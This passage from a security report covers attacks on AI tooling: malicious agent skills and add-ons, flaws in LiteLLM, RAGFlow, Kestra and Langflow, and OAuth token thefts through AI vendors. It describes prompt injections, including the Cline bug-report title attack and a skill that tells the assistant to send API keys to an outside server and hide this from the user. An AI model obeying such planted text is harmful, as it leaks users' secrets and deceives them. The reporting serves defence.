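Nothing else changed, and the agent's messages still reached the right people. If Larkmoor's support assistant had used this connector, Dana would have received her reply about the broken table as usual, but the attacker would also have received a copy, including her name, her order number and whatever else the assistant had written. The attack required no prompt injection or model failure because the connector already had permission to send email.

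An imitation can also appear in an official store. On October 29, 2026, the add-on store inside the Cursor editor offered a doctored copy of Anthropic's Claude Code add-on for about 11 hours. Focused Hunts' *Tampered Claude Code Extension in the Cursor Marketplace Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes how the copy tried to give the attacker a lasting way to log in remotely to each developer's computer. Cursor says that at most 5,000 users were affected and that the remote login failed on most machines. The company also warns that removing the add-on leaves the attacker's scripts behind.

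#### OpenClaw and the ClawHavoc counts

The largest known wave of malicious add-ons hit OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, files and messaging. Users share its add-ons, called skills, through a public marketplace named ClawHub. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported malicious packages there in early 2026 that posed as skills and ran hidden commands. Because OpenClaw has broad access to the computer, a skill can download more malware or copy private files. Google adds that a badly written skill can expose passwords even if its author meant no harm.

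On February 1, 2026, Koi Security published an audit of ClawHub and named the main campaign it found ClawHavoc. The campaign's skills had useful-sounding descriptions, such as tools for tracking cryptocurrency. Their instructions told the user to first install another program, which was the malware. On Macs it was usually Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

Published figures for ClawHavoc range from 341 to 1,184, mainly because people counted different things at different times. Koi examined the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of those to ClawHavoc, so even the lowest commonly cited figure slightly overstates the campaign's size. By mid-February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count had reached 824. The figure of 1,184 comes from Antiy, a Chinese security company, which counted malicious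 packages over the marketplace's whole history.

Between Koi's first and second counts, the number of malicious skills rose, but their share of the marketplace fell from about 12% to under 8%. The figures don't include how many people installed a malicious skill. ClawHub has since begun scanning every skill it publishes.

#### What 157 confirmed cases had in common

The most careful study of malicious skills, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers 98,380 skills collected in January 2026 from two community directories, SkillsMP and Skills.rest. These directories list skills stored in public GitHub repositories for assistants such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Neither directory is ClawHub, so the study's results do not confirm or contradict the ClawHavoc counts.

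The researchers first scanned every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords. They used a language model to look for manipulative wording in the instructions, which simple text searches would miss. This left 4,287 candidates.

They then ran each candidate in a sealed-off test environment containing fake keys, and recorded which files it opened and which servers it contacted. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each one, and counted it as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the collection.

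Without the second and third steps, a count based on the first scan would have been 27 times as high. Many of the skills that the reviewers rejected were legitimate security tools, which also handle passwords and probe systems.

On the other hand, Liu and colleagues note that 157 is a minimum for the number of malicious skills. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a malicious skill that waited longer to act could pass. The team checked 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. If that sample was typical, the method missed about 80 malicious skills among the candidates. Most of the others in the sample contained code that had not run within the time limit, and the researchers could not determine what it would have done. They also did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

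The directories later removed all 157 skills, which the researchers treat as independent confirmation. The removals are weaker evidence than the researchers' own tests, because a directory may well delete anything a university team reports as malware.

Some of the skills had innocent names. One called math-calculator gave an outsider control of the user's machine, and another called email secretly sent the attacker a copy of every message, as postmark-mcp had. A single attacker who imitated well-known brands produced 54.1% of the confirmed malicious skills, so the study's percentages partly reflect the habits of one person or group.

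The researchers found 632 separate deliberately harmful features, which they call flaws, in the 157 skills. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in each skill's file of written instructions. Only 8.5% were in program files, so a scanner that reads only those files would miss the other 91.5%.

Liu and colleagues class 209 of the 632 flaws (33.1%) as prompt injections, or attacks through instructions to the model. The instruction files contained 532 of the flaws (84.2%), so even if all 209 prompt injections were in those files, at least 323 of the flaws there were something else. The most common flaw was a direction to download a program from the internet and run it, which an attacker can write into a page of instructions as easily as into a script.

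The attackers had two main strategies and seldom combined them. Most used the assistant as a convenient way to run ordinary malware. In 110 skills, they downloaded and ran outside code, mostly to steal credentials, without trying to override the assistant's instructions. In another 16, they tried to override the instructions but did not download code, and in eight they did both.

The study's title comes from a kind of sentence that attackers write for the model. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a similar one in a skill that told the assistant to send API keys and other secrets to an outside server as "maintenance". The skill also advised the model not to tell the user, since this might cause confusion. The file had been on VirusTotal for nearly two months without being detected. Google sells the AI tool that eventually flagged it, so it has a reason to stress what older scanners miss,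 but the low share of flaws in program files also suggests that those scanners miss such attacks.

Researchers have also built malicious skills as demonstrations. Liu and colleagues cite one from Cato CTRL, a security research team, that delivered ransomware, and an experiment in which Schmotz and colleagues got past Claude Code's safeguards using only instruction files.

### Instructions hidden in a bug report

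Some companies also run coding assistants unattended inside their build pipelines, often to sort the bug reports on a project's GitHub page. On a public project anyone can file a report, so the assistant reads text from strangers. If it can also run commands, a stranger may be able to run commands on the company's machine by putting instructions in a bug report.

This happened to Cline, a popular open-source coding assistant. Its developers had set up a Claude-based agent to read each new report and suggest a reply. Adnan Khan, an independent security researcher, found that each report's title went straight into the agent's instructions, so an attacker could put a command in the title and have the agent run it.

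The agent's job did not hold the credentials for releasing Cline, but it shared a build cache with the job that did. Khan worked out that an attacker could use the agent to leave malicious files in the cache, wait for the nightly release job to load them, and copy the release credentials. UNC6780 also poisoned build caches in its May campaign.

Khan tested the method on a copy of the project and published the finding on February 9, 2026, after private warnings to Cline brought no useful answer. Cline removed the agent the same day and began cancelling its release credentials, but by its own account it cancelled the wrong npm token and left a working one in place.

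On February 17, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. According to Khan, another person had found the test material and used it against Cline itself. The version stayed on npm for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times.

When developers installed the unauthorised version, they also got OpenClaw, a legitimate program but a second agent that they had not asked for. The unauthorised version contained no credential stealer, but the attacker could have used the same token to send them much more harmful software.

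## How do attackers break into the AI servers a company runs itself?

Many companies run AI gateways, retrieval systems and orchestration platforms on their own servers. An attacker who can reach one of these servers over the internet can exploit a flaw in it without poisoning a package or waiting for a developer to install an add-on.

These servers are worth attacking because gateways hold many keys in one place and orchestration platforms run code by design. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis for the security company Sysdig, writes that one record in a LiteLLM database often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and an Amazon cloud credential. (A CVE number identifies a publicly recorded software flaw.)

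The central IT department may not know the server exists. Clark reports that application teams often set up gateways outside the normal security review, and that nobody may be monitoring them even when they hold live provider keys. In a May post on misconfigured AI applications, Microsoft (2026) describes companies moving such software rapidly from experiments to wide use. Settings a developer chose for a quick trial can stay in place after the server starts handling real customers.

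### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

In August 2026, Microsoft published investigations of break-ins at a LiteLLM gateway, a Kestra orchestration platform and a server running RAGFlow, which prepares company documents and retrieves them for a model. The investigations cover one case of each, so they show what attackers did but not how often they do it.

#### LiteLLM: from stolen keys to a hidden login

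Microsoft judges with high confidence that the attackers likely got in by exploiting the gateway's internet-facing side. It is less certain which flaw they used, but the evidence fits a combination of CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-48710, which together let someone run commands on the gateway without a key.

The attackers' commands ran as part of the gateway program, which kept its secrets in environment variables. Their code read the variables and sent anything that looked like a key, token or password to a server they controlled. It tried three ways of sending the data in turn, in case the gateway lacked one of the tools or the company blocked a connection. The attackers were looking for the provider keys, the gateway's master key and the login for its database.

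Next, the attackers downloaded a program disguised as an ordinary Linux service and used it to survey the machine. They checked whether they could get administrator rights without a password, which network ports were open, and whether other criminals were already using the server to mine cryptocurrency.

Mining means doing calculations in return for digital coins. Criminals like to mine on other people's computers because the owners pay for the electricity and hardware. These attackers prepared the server for XMRig, a common mining program, changed a processor setting to speed it up, and deleted the scheduled jobs that restarted rival miners.

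The miner was the part of the break-in an administrator was most likely to notice, but the attackers also used the stolen database login to connect to the gateway's database, which ran separately in Microsoft's cloud. They copied its records of models and virtual keys and sent them out in small pieces.

Those records could include provider keys, which an attacker can use immediately. The virtual keys were probably less useful. Bishop Fox's *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis by a security testing company, explains that LiteLLM stores virtual keys only as hashes, which are scrambled values that are very hard to turn back into the original keys.

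To keep their access, the attackers added a login key to a service account, which is an account used by a program rather than a person. They also set hidden programs to restart themselves and marked files so that ordinary attempts to delete them would fail. The attackers could still have logged in if the company had only updated LiteLLM and removed the miner.

#### RAGFlow: copying keys as users entered them

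The attackers first got the RAGFlow server to fetch a web address they chose. The address belonged to a testing service that records visits, so they learned that the server would make requests for them. Several days later, they ran their own code on the server.

Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers likely came in through the exposed RAGFlow application, but low confidence about which flaw let them run code. Several published flaws could have allowed this, though some work only for a logged-in user. All the activity took place inside the same RAGFlow program, so Microsoft could not tell from its records which flaw the attackers used.

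The attackers installed a hook inside RAGFlow itself, which ran whenever RAGFlow saved a user's settings for a model provider.

The attackers' code first searched the server for the RAGFlow installation and the part that handles those settings. It wrote the hook to a hidden file, then altered RAGFlow's start-up code to load that file every time the service started. When a user entered a provider key, RAGFlow saved it as usual and the hook sent a copy to the attackers, along with the provider's name, the model and the address for requests. If sending failed, the hook suppressed the error, so the user saw nothing wrong.

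The hook could not capture keys that users had entered before the attackers installed it, but it would have captured their replacements. If Larkmoor had suspected a leak, cancelled its OpenAI key and pasted a new one into RAGFlow, the hook would have sent the new key to the attackers within moments. Replacing stolen keys is normally the right response, but on this server it would have helped only after somebody had found and removed the hook.

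Microsoft saw no mining on the RAGFlow server and no sign of an attacker typing commands. With no miner using up the processor, users had little reason to suspect a problem.

#### Kestra: reading the neighbours' secrets

In the Kestra case, Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers likely used CVE-2026-49869, a flaw that lets a stranger bypass the login page. In its summary of the three cases, however, Microsoft describes the flaw only as relevant background to an attack on the exposed server.

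Once past the login, the attackers created a workflow whose task was to run their commands. Kestra carried it out like any other workflow.

Companies usually run programs like Kestra in containers, which isolate programs from one another on the same machine. Docker, a widely used container manager, receives commands through a connection called a socket. Workflow platforms often have access to this socket so they can start a new container for each task. On this server, the attackers could use the socket from inside Kestra's container.

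The attackers queried Docker for details of the other containers, including their environment variables, so they could read another program's secrets without breaking into that program. If Larkmoor ran its order system in a container next to Kestra and kept the database password in an environment variable, the attackers would have had the password even if the order system itself was well secured.

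The attackers also downloaded XMRig from its public release page, renamed it and ran it in the background. Later they used another workflow to fetch a script that collected more data. They saved the output in Kestra's store for small pieces of workflow data, which left fewer unfamiliar files for an investigator to find.

The same people may have been behind more than one of the three break-ins, because Microsoft links one internet address to scans of several of the targets. Microsoft does not name a culprit. Some of the attackers' code had the tidy structure and explanatory comments typical of AI-written programs, but Microsoft draws no conclusion about who or what wrote it.

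### Langflow and ransomware in 2025

Attackers were breaking into orchestration platforms more than a year before Microsoft published these cases. In April 2025 they began exploiting CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow. Langflow lets users write Python code for their workflows and has a function that checks the code for mistakes. Anyone who could reach the server could use this function without logging in, and the check could run part of the code they submitted.

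CrowdStrike reported that attackers used the flaw to collect credentials and install malware, including ransomware. Attackers can make money from ransomware and mining software on almost any server, so neither shows that they were interested in AI. The RAGFlow hook is stronger evidence, because whoever wrote it had to learn how RAGFlow saves provider keys. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* likewise reports that attackers who targeted decoy servers had adapted their tools to the internal workings of individual AI products.

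Censys (2026), a company that continuously scans the internet, counts 18 recorded flaws in Langflow from 2024 to 2026. Fourteen scored above 8 on the industry's ten-point severity scale, and attackers are known to have exploited four.

### LiteLLM's flaws from April to September 2026

In March 2026, UNC6780 put malicious code into two LiteLLM releases. The flaws that became public from April onwards were mistakes in LiteLLM's own code. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added three of them to its catalogue of exploited flaws, which sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them.

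| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 18 | LiteLLM releases version 1.83.7, which fixes the database flaw (CVE-2026-42208) and the command flaw (CVE-2026-42271) |
| April 20 | Both flaws become public |
| April 24 | GitHub adds the warning about the database flaw to its main advisory database |
| April 26 | Sysdig logs the first attempt to exploit the database flaw |
| May 8 | CISA lists the database flaw and gives agencies three days |
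| May 26 | A flaw in Starlette, a component of LiteLLM, becomes public (CVE-2026-48710) |
| June 1 | Horizon3.ai, a security-testing company, confirms that the Starlette flaw and the command flaw work together |
| June 8 | CISA lists the command flaw and gives agencies two weeks |
| June 30 | A flaw in LiteLLM's MCP connection becomes public (CVE-2026-59822); version 1.84.0 fixes it |
| September 2 | CISA lists the MCP flaw |

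Sources give different release dates for version 1.83.7. Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) gives May 8, while Bishop Fox gives April 18. April 18 is more likely, because LiteLLM says it released the fix for the database flaw before publishing its warning. Both flaws entered the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) on May 8, which may explain the later date.

A company still worried about the March attack might have stayed on version 1.82.6, the last release before the poisoned ones. That would have kept out the malicious code but left the database flaw open. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* shows that the flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 until the fix.

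#### The database flaw and the 36 hours

When an application sends a request to LiteLLM, the gateway looks up the application's key in its database. The affected versions inserted the key directly into the text of the database query, so an attacker could send a false key containing database commands, and the database would run them before LiteLLM had verified the key. This was SQL injection, an old type of flaw that Mandiant's testers had also found behind chatbots.

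Clark recorded the first attempt 36 hours and seven minutes after the warning appeared in GitHub's main database, where many automated security tools pick up such notices. LiteLLM had published the warning on its own project page four days before it reached the database. An attacker watching that page therefore had more than five days to prepare, while companies had eight days to install the fix before the first attempt.

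The attacker clearly knew what LiteLLM stores, and went straight to the three tables that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings. When one table name returned nothing, the attacker retried it with LiteLLM's capitalization. Clark concludes that the attacker either had read LiteLLM's public source code or had help from a language model.

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) lists the flaw as exploited within 36 hours, but Clark found no sign that the attacker obtained a usable key. Bishop Fox's analysis of the code suggests that these attempts could not have worked. LiteLLM hashes anything formatted like a normal key before putting it into the query, which makes hidden commands harmless, and the fake keys Clark logged had that format. The gateway also gives the same "unauthorised" reply whatever the database finds, so its replies could not have contained the stolen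 data the attacker expected.

The flaw was still dangerous. Bishop Fox exploited it in a test by making the database pause before answering. An attacker could work out the contents of the whole table of virtual keys by asking a long series of yes-or-no questions and timing the replies. The requests would look like those of a badly configured application in the logs. With the standard set-up, the attacker could also change the database, because LiteLLM's database account had full administrator rights.

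CISA's May 8 listing does not establish that anyone managed this, because its catalogue includes flaws that attackers have only tried to exploit. The 36-hour figure is good evidence of how soon attackers begin trying, but weak evidence of how soon they succeed.

#### How two lesser flaws add up to entry without a password

A gateway administrator who adds an MCP server can test the connection before saving it. Some MCP servers are programs that run on the gateway's own machine, so the test page accepts a command and runs it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail*, the LiteLLM gateway checked that the user had a valid key but not that the key belonged to an administrator, so anyone with an ordinary virtual key could run any command on the server.

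This was serious, but an outsider first needed a key. LiteLLM checks keys with the help of Starlette, a component that many Python web applications use to handle requests. Every web request includes the name of the site it is meant for. Starlette did not check this name properly, so an attacker could use a malformed one to get past LiteLLM's key check, though that alone did not let them run commands.

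Together, the flaws let an attacker without a key reach a page that ran commands. Horizon3.ai rated the combination 10 out of 10, while GitHub had scored the command flaw alone at 8.7. The April update protected against the combination and was available more than five weeks before the Starlette flaw became public. By late May, a company that had postponed the update because it believed outsiders needed a key had misjudged the risk.

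A week after Horizon3.ai confirmed the combination, CISA added the command flaw to its catalogue. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* takes the listing as confirmation that attackers were exploiting the flaw. The listing does not show whether they used the combination or already had keys. The evidence in Microsoft's LiteLLM case fits the combination. If the attackers did use it, the April update would have blocked them.

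The command flaw also made virtual keys far more valuable to a thief. On an unpatched gateway, anyone who stole one of Larkmoor's virtual keys could take over the server that held the provider keys.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three more flaws that together let a user with a default low-privilege account become an administrator and then run code. The company also demonstrated that an attacker who controls the gateway can insert tool-use instructions into the traffic of a coding agent such as Claude Code. The attacker could then move from the gateway to the machines of developers who rely on it.

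Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes a flaw that let any logged-in user change the LiteLLM gateway's settings, including the location of the logo on its web page. An attacker could read a file of secrets by setting the logo's location to that file and then requesting the logo. The paper also reports about 3,900 requests from 73 internet addresses to LiteLLM's administration functions. Some used the logo method, and others tried common default keys.

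#### The MCP flaw

LiteLLM's MCP connection accepts both LiteLLM's own keys and tokens for outside services such as GitHub. Shriki (2026), in the Wiz study *Off Guard*, describes a flaw in how the gateway told them apart. When a credential failed the check for LiteLLM keys, the gateway treated it as a token for another service and let the request through, even if the credential was a single made-up character.

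The intruder could then use any tool the company had made available to all users of the gateway. If one of those tools searched a customer database, the intruder could search it too. The risk was much lower if the only tool was a public holiday calendar.

The flaw was disclosed on June 30, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-59822*. *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists version 1.84.0 as the fix. Shriki confirmed that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of internet-facing gateways and recorded attackers using it against Wiz's decoys. CISA listed the flaw on September 2, about two months after the disclosure, according to the software-security company Corgea.

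### Gateways that anyone could open

Attackers can break into some gateways without exploiting a software flaw, because LiteLLM's default master key is public and some companies never change it. In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the default key, including 191 that required no key.

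Shriki found that a gateway without a login treated every visitor as an administrator. Administrators can write small programs, called guardrails, that check the requests passing through the gateway. The gateway ran these programs with full control of its machine, so any visitor could take over the server by submitting a malicious guardrail.

LiteLLM has fixed the unsafe guardrails and the automatic administrator rights. It still lets administrators forward requests to any address, including addresses inside the company's cloud account. Shriki showed that an administrator can use this feature to obtain the server's cloud credentials, but notes that this does not count as a flaw because only administrators should be able to use it. That restriction does not protect a gateway that still accepts the default key.

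### How many servers are exposed?

The most comprehensive recent count comes from Censys, which looked for 43 AI tools and found them at more than 294,000 internet addresses, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported the figures in July 2026. Over the same nine months, the number of exposed Langflow servers rose by 169% and LiteLLM servers by 97%.

The number of addresses differs from the number of companies because one firm may have dozens, and other addresses belong to hobbyists, universities or researchers running decoys. The growth rates are more informative than the total, as long as Censys looked for the same tools in the same way each time.

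An exposed server may still be well protected. *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr's study for the security company Intruder, counted both exposed servers and those that let anyone in. The products studied include Ollama, which runs AI models on a company's own machines, and Open WebUI, which provides a chat page for those models.

| Software | Servers found on the internet | Open without a login | Approximate share | Count |
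|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | More than 5,200 | 1,652 | 32% | Marr, by May 2026 |
| Langflow | More than 300 | 25 | 8% | Marr, by May 2026 |
| LiteLLM | 3,074 | 191 | 6% | Expert Insights, on Wiz's scan of February 2026 |
| Flowise | More than 2,650 | 92 | 3% | Marr, by May 2026 |
| Open WebUI | More than 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% | Marr, by May 2026 |

Most of these products had a login on the great majority of their exposed servers. A login stops casual visitors, but it would not have stopped the attacks that bypassed the login in Kestra or LiteLLM. Protection against those attacks depends on whether the company had installed the update, which these counts do not measure. Censys calls any internet-facing Langflow server a critical finding because attackers can exploit several of Langflow's flaws without logging in. That warning is sensible for administrators, but it overstates the danger to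 up-to-date servers.

Marr found just over 300 Langflow servers, while University of Georgia's *Langflow flaw* cites an estimate of more than 74,000 from ProCircular, a security company. The larger figure is undated and would equal a quarter of all the addresses Censys found for 43 tools. Scanners recognise a product by clues such as the text of its web page, so they can count unrelated servers if the test is too loose or miss real installations if it is too strict. Until someone reconciles the methods, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many Langflow servers attackers can reach.

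## How do attackers reach company data through AI services connected to SaaS platforms?

Attackers can steal a company's data through an AI service it rents, even if the company runs no AI servers of its own. Many companies keep their customer records in Salesforce, a SaaS platform for sales and support teams, and their email and documents in Google Workspace. A company must give an AI service access to this data before the service can work with it, and attackers who break into the service's vendor can then use that access.

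### How an AI service gets access

Suppose Larkmoor's sales team rents a chat agent for the company's website and wants it to recognise returning customers. A sales manager clicks "connect", logs in to Salesforce with her password and confirms the login on her phone. Salesforce then shows her a consent screen listing the permissions, called scopes, that the chat agent's vendor is requesting, such as reading contacts or editing support cases. When she agrees, Salesforce gives the vendor OAuth tokens that work only within those scopes.

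The vendor usually receives an access token and a refresh token. It sends the access token with each request for data, and that token often expires within hours. The refresh token lasts much longer and lets the vendor get new access tokens without asking the manager to log in again. Agarwal, writing for the security company Averlon, explains that the vendor keeps these tokens on its own servers. A vendor with a thousand customers may therefore hold the tokens for a thousand companies' data in one place.

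Salesforce checked the manager's password and phone when she set up the connection. It doesn't repeat those checks for every request, because the chat agent works through the night and has no phone to confirm a login. A thief with working tokens can often skip the checks too. To shut the thief out, the company has to cancel the tokens themselves. Wes (2026), in *The account stealing your data may not be human*, warns that resetting a user's password and second login factor can leave a stolen token working.

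The theft is also hard to detect because the requests appear to come from an app the company approved, and that app may normally copy customer records.

### The Drift thefts of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. In August 2025, attackers used the tokens that Drift's customers had granted it to copy data from those customers' Salesforce accounts.

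The break-in had begun months earlier. Clari/Salesloft reports on its *Trust Center* that the attackers had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

In its case study *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), the security company SpecterOps offers an explanation of how the attackers got from GitHub to Amazon's cloud. Salesloft kept the secrets for releasing its software in GitHub, so anyone who controlled the GitHub account could also reach the cloud. This fits what Mandiant found when it investigated for Salesloft, which is that the attackers had used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets and had copied some from environment variables. But CyberScoop pointed out that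 Salesloft had not explained how the attackers first got into GitHub, and Salesloft's later summary of Mandiant's work does not explain it either.

#### What the attackers took

The fullest account of the next stage is Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the attackers took data from Salesforce between August 8 and at least August 18. In one sequence of queries, they counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's Salesforce. They also fetched details of users and cases, and exported large volumes of data from many companies. One of their programs was named "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests that its author built it to collect data from one organisation after another.

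Google thinks the attackers mainly wanted credentials. After copying the data, they searched it for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Salesloft published an example query that looked for secrets in a field of the support cases. People who ask a software company for help sometimes paste a key or password into their message, and the company's support records may keep it for years. A theft from one company's Salesforce could therefore also give the attackers a way into its customers' systems.

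The attackers deleted their query jobs afterwards. This did not affect the logs, so companies could still check what had happened.

#### How Salesloft noticed, and how the damage grew

In its first notice to customers, Salesloft said only that it had detected "a security issue" in Drift and had cut the connections to Salesforce as a precaution. Google says the tokens were cancelled on August 20, two days after the last theft it reports. Salesloft does not explain in its notices how it detected the issue.

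Drift's genuine requests came from a fixed list of internet addresses, while the attackers used rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Salesloft later told its partners to treat any successful use of a Drift token from an unlisted address as suspicious. Customers could have seen the unlisted addresses in their own logs, but only if they were monitoring an app they already trusted.

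Salesloft at first told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. On August 28, Larsen and his colleagues reported that the attackers also had tokens for Drift Email and had used them on August 9 to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen's team advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16.

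Cleanup was harder for customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key, because they had to cancel the key at that service themselves. Salesloft managed the OAuth connections centrally and could cancel those tokens itself.

#### How many companies lost data

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News later reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that the breach had affected them. The true number of victims is probably between the two, because Google's figure may include companies that lost nothing and the lower figure omits victims that did not disclose the breach.

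SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) gives a similar figure, "up to 700 victims", but for a year-long campaign in which attackers also tricked Salesforce users into approving a malicious app and stole tokens from two more software vendors, Gainsight and Klue. If Drift alone affected more than 700 companies, the total for the whole campaign must be higher than SC Media's figure. SC Media also blames the ShinyHunters group, whereas Google tracks the Drift attackers as UNC6395.

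### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

The Drift thefts began with connections that companies had approved. In a 2026 case, one employee's sign-up to an outside AI tool was enough.

Vercel, which runs websites and applications for other companies, disclosed on April 19, 2026, that an attacker had entered some of its internal systems. Vercel (2026) traces the attack to Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into the internal systems.

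The attacker read Vercel customers' environment variables that were not marked "sensitive". Once a customer marks a variable this way, nobody can read its value back. Vercel warned a limited group of customers and later found a small number of additional accounts, but has not published a total. It also worked with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket to check the packages it publishes, and found no tampering. Vercel closed the incident in October.

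Context.ai confirmed the main link on the day of Vercel's disclosure. Its *Security Update* (2026) says that the attacker appears to have used a stolen OAuth token to reach Vercel's Google Workspace. The token came from AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents made documents and presentations and could also act in users' other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the "Allow All" permissions.

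Vercel and Context.ai blame different failures. Vercel stresses that the compromise of Context.ai's app may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations, while Context.ai stresses that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant broad access to Vercel's Workspace. Both explanations can be true, since the attack needed the stolen token and the broad permission.

Context.ai discovered the break-in to its Amazon cloud environment in March. It hired CrowdStrike to investigate, told one affected customer and shut the environment down. It did not learn until April 19, with information from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken users' OAuth tokens too. Shutting down a vendor's servers does not cancel tokens that someone has already copied, because Google decides whether to accept them. For about a month, the attacker could have used any stolen tokens while users did not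 know they had a reason to disconnect the app.

The origin of the break-in at Context.ai is less certain. Trend Micro traces it to an infection in about February with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords. *Game Over For Trust*, by the analyst firm Forrester, adds that a Context.ai employee got the malware from a cheat for the online game Roblox. Neither Vercel nor Context.ai mentions the infection in its notice. Forrester also writes that the attackers got into Context.ai customers' environments, but Context.ai says its enterprise customers, who run its software on their own systems, were unaffected.

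### Fireworks AI and its customers, October 2026

Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). On October 6, 2026, it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The attacker had reached the API keys and tokens that some customers had stored with Fireworks for testing jobs.

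In October, Fireworks had no evidence that anyone had touched customers' datasets or models. On November 9, it reported that the attacker had taken billing information and, from a limited number of accounts, datasets and parts of models. The attacker had also returned by another route on October 24, reaching Fireworks' development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them, which had suffered a breach the day before.

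David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares the notices of three companies that traced losses to Fireworks. Their losses came about in different ways.

Uber had built a cloud storage area for its vendor. On October 7, the attacker logged in with the vendor's valid credentials and read data from drivers' licences without triggering Uber's alerts. Fireworks had started to contain the breach on October 6. Uber heard from its vendor on October 9 and then cut the connections.

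Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records showing what Cursor's coding agents did during tasks. Some of these records contained credentials that nobody had removed. According to David, those credentials led to the doctored Claude Code add-on that appeared in Cursor's store on October 29. The attack therefore passed from Fireworks, an AI vendor, to its customer Cursor, and then to Cursor's users.

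An attacker stole chats by users of Notion, a notes and document-sharing app, from Fireworks AI. Notion reports in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that it used Fireworks to sort users' conversations with Notion AI by type. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that a small set of data had been stolen, which proved to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted its data there a day later. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the attacker might also have customer data, and on November 8 it confirmed which data. The breach affected under 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of the chats weren't labeled with who wrote them.

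KIberblick, a German AI news site, reports in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) that Fireworks should not have had those chats, because it had promised in its contract with Notion to keep no data. Notion learned during its investigation that the Fireworks services it used had kept some anyway.

All three companies point to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three losses. Fireworks has not said how the attacker first got its credentials.

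Other vendors to AI developers reported breaches in the same weeks. OpenCode, which makes a coding assistant, warned that a breach of its Console service might have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of users (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026). WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev also disclosed breaches (Arghire, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, 2026).

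### Is this an AI problem or a supplier problem?

In the published accounts of the Drift, Context.ai and Fireworks incidents, the attackers used credentials that a vendor held or read data stored on the vendor's systems. They did not need a model to make a mistake, such as an assistant inside a SaaS product sending data to a stranger because of a prompt injection.

| Case | What the attacker used | What the attacker reached | Where AI came in |
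|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | OAuth tokens that Salesloft held | Customers' Salesforce records and a few email accounts | The customers had connected an AI chat agent |
| Context.ai and Vercel | An employee's OAuth token | The employee's Google account, then Vercel's systems | The product's agents could act in users' other applications |
| Fireworks and Uber | The vendor's login to Uber's storage | Data from drivers' licences | The vendor sold AI services |
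| Fireworks and Cursor | A key that Cursor had given Fireworks | Records of coding agents, and through them the add-on store | The agents' records contained credentials |
| Fireworks and Notion | Access to Fireworks' systems | Conversations with Notion AI | The stolen data consisted of AI chats |

Many security specialists would call this third-party risk, the old problem that the safety of a company's data depends on the security of every supplier with access to it. Forrester takes this view of the Vercel case and argues that companies have adopted SaaS products faster than they have learned to secure them. SpecterOps makes a similar point about Drift. Customers who connected it made the security of their Salesforce data depend on Salesloft's cloud, though most probably didn't think of it that way.

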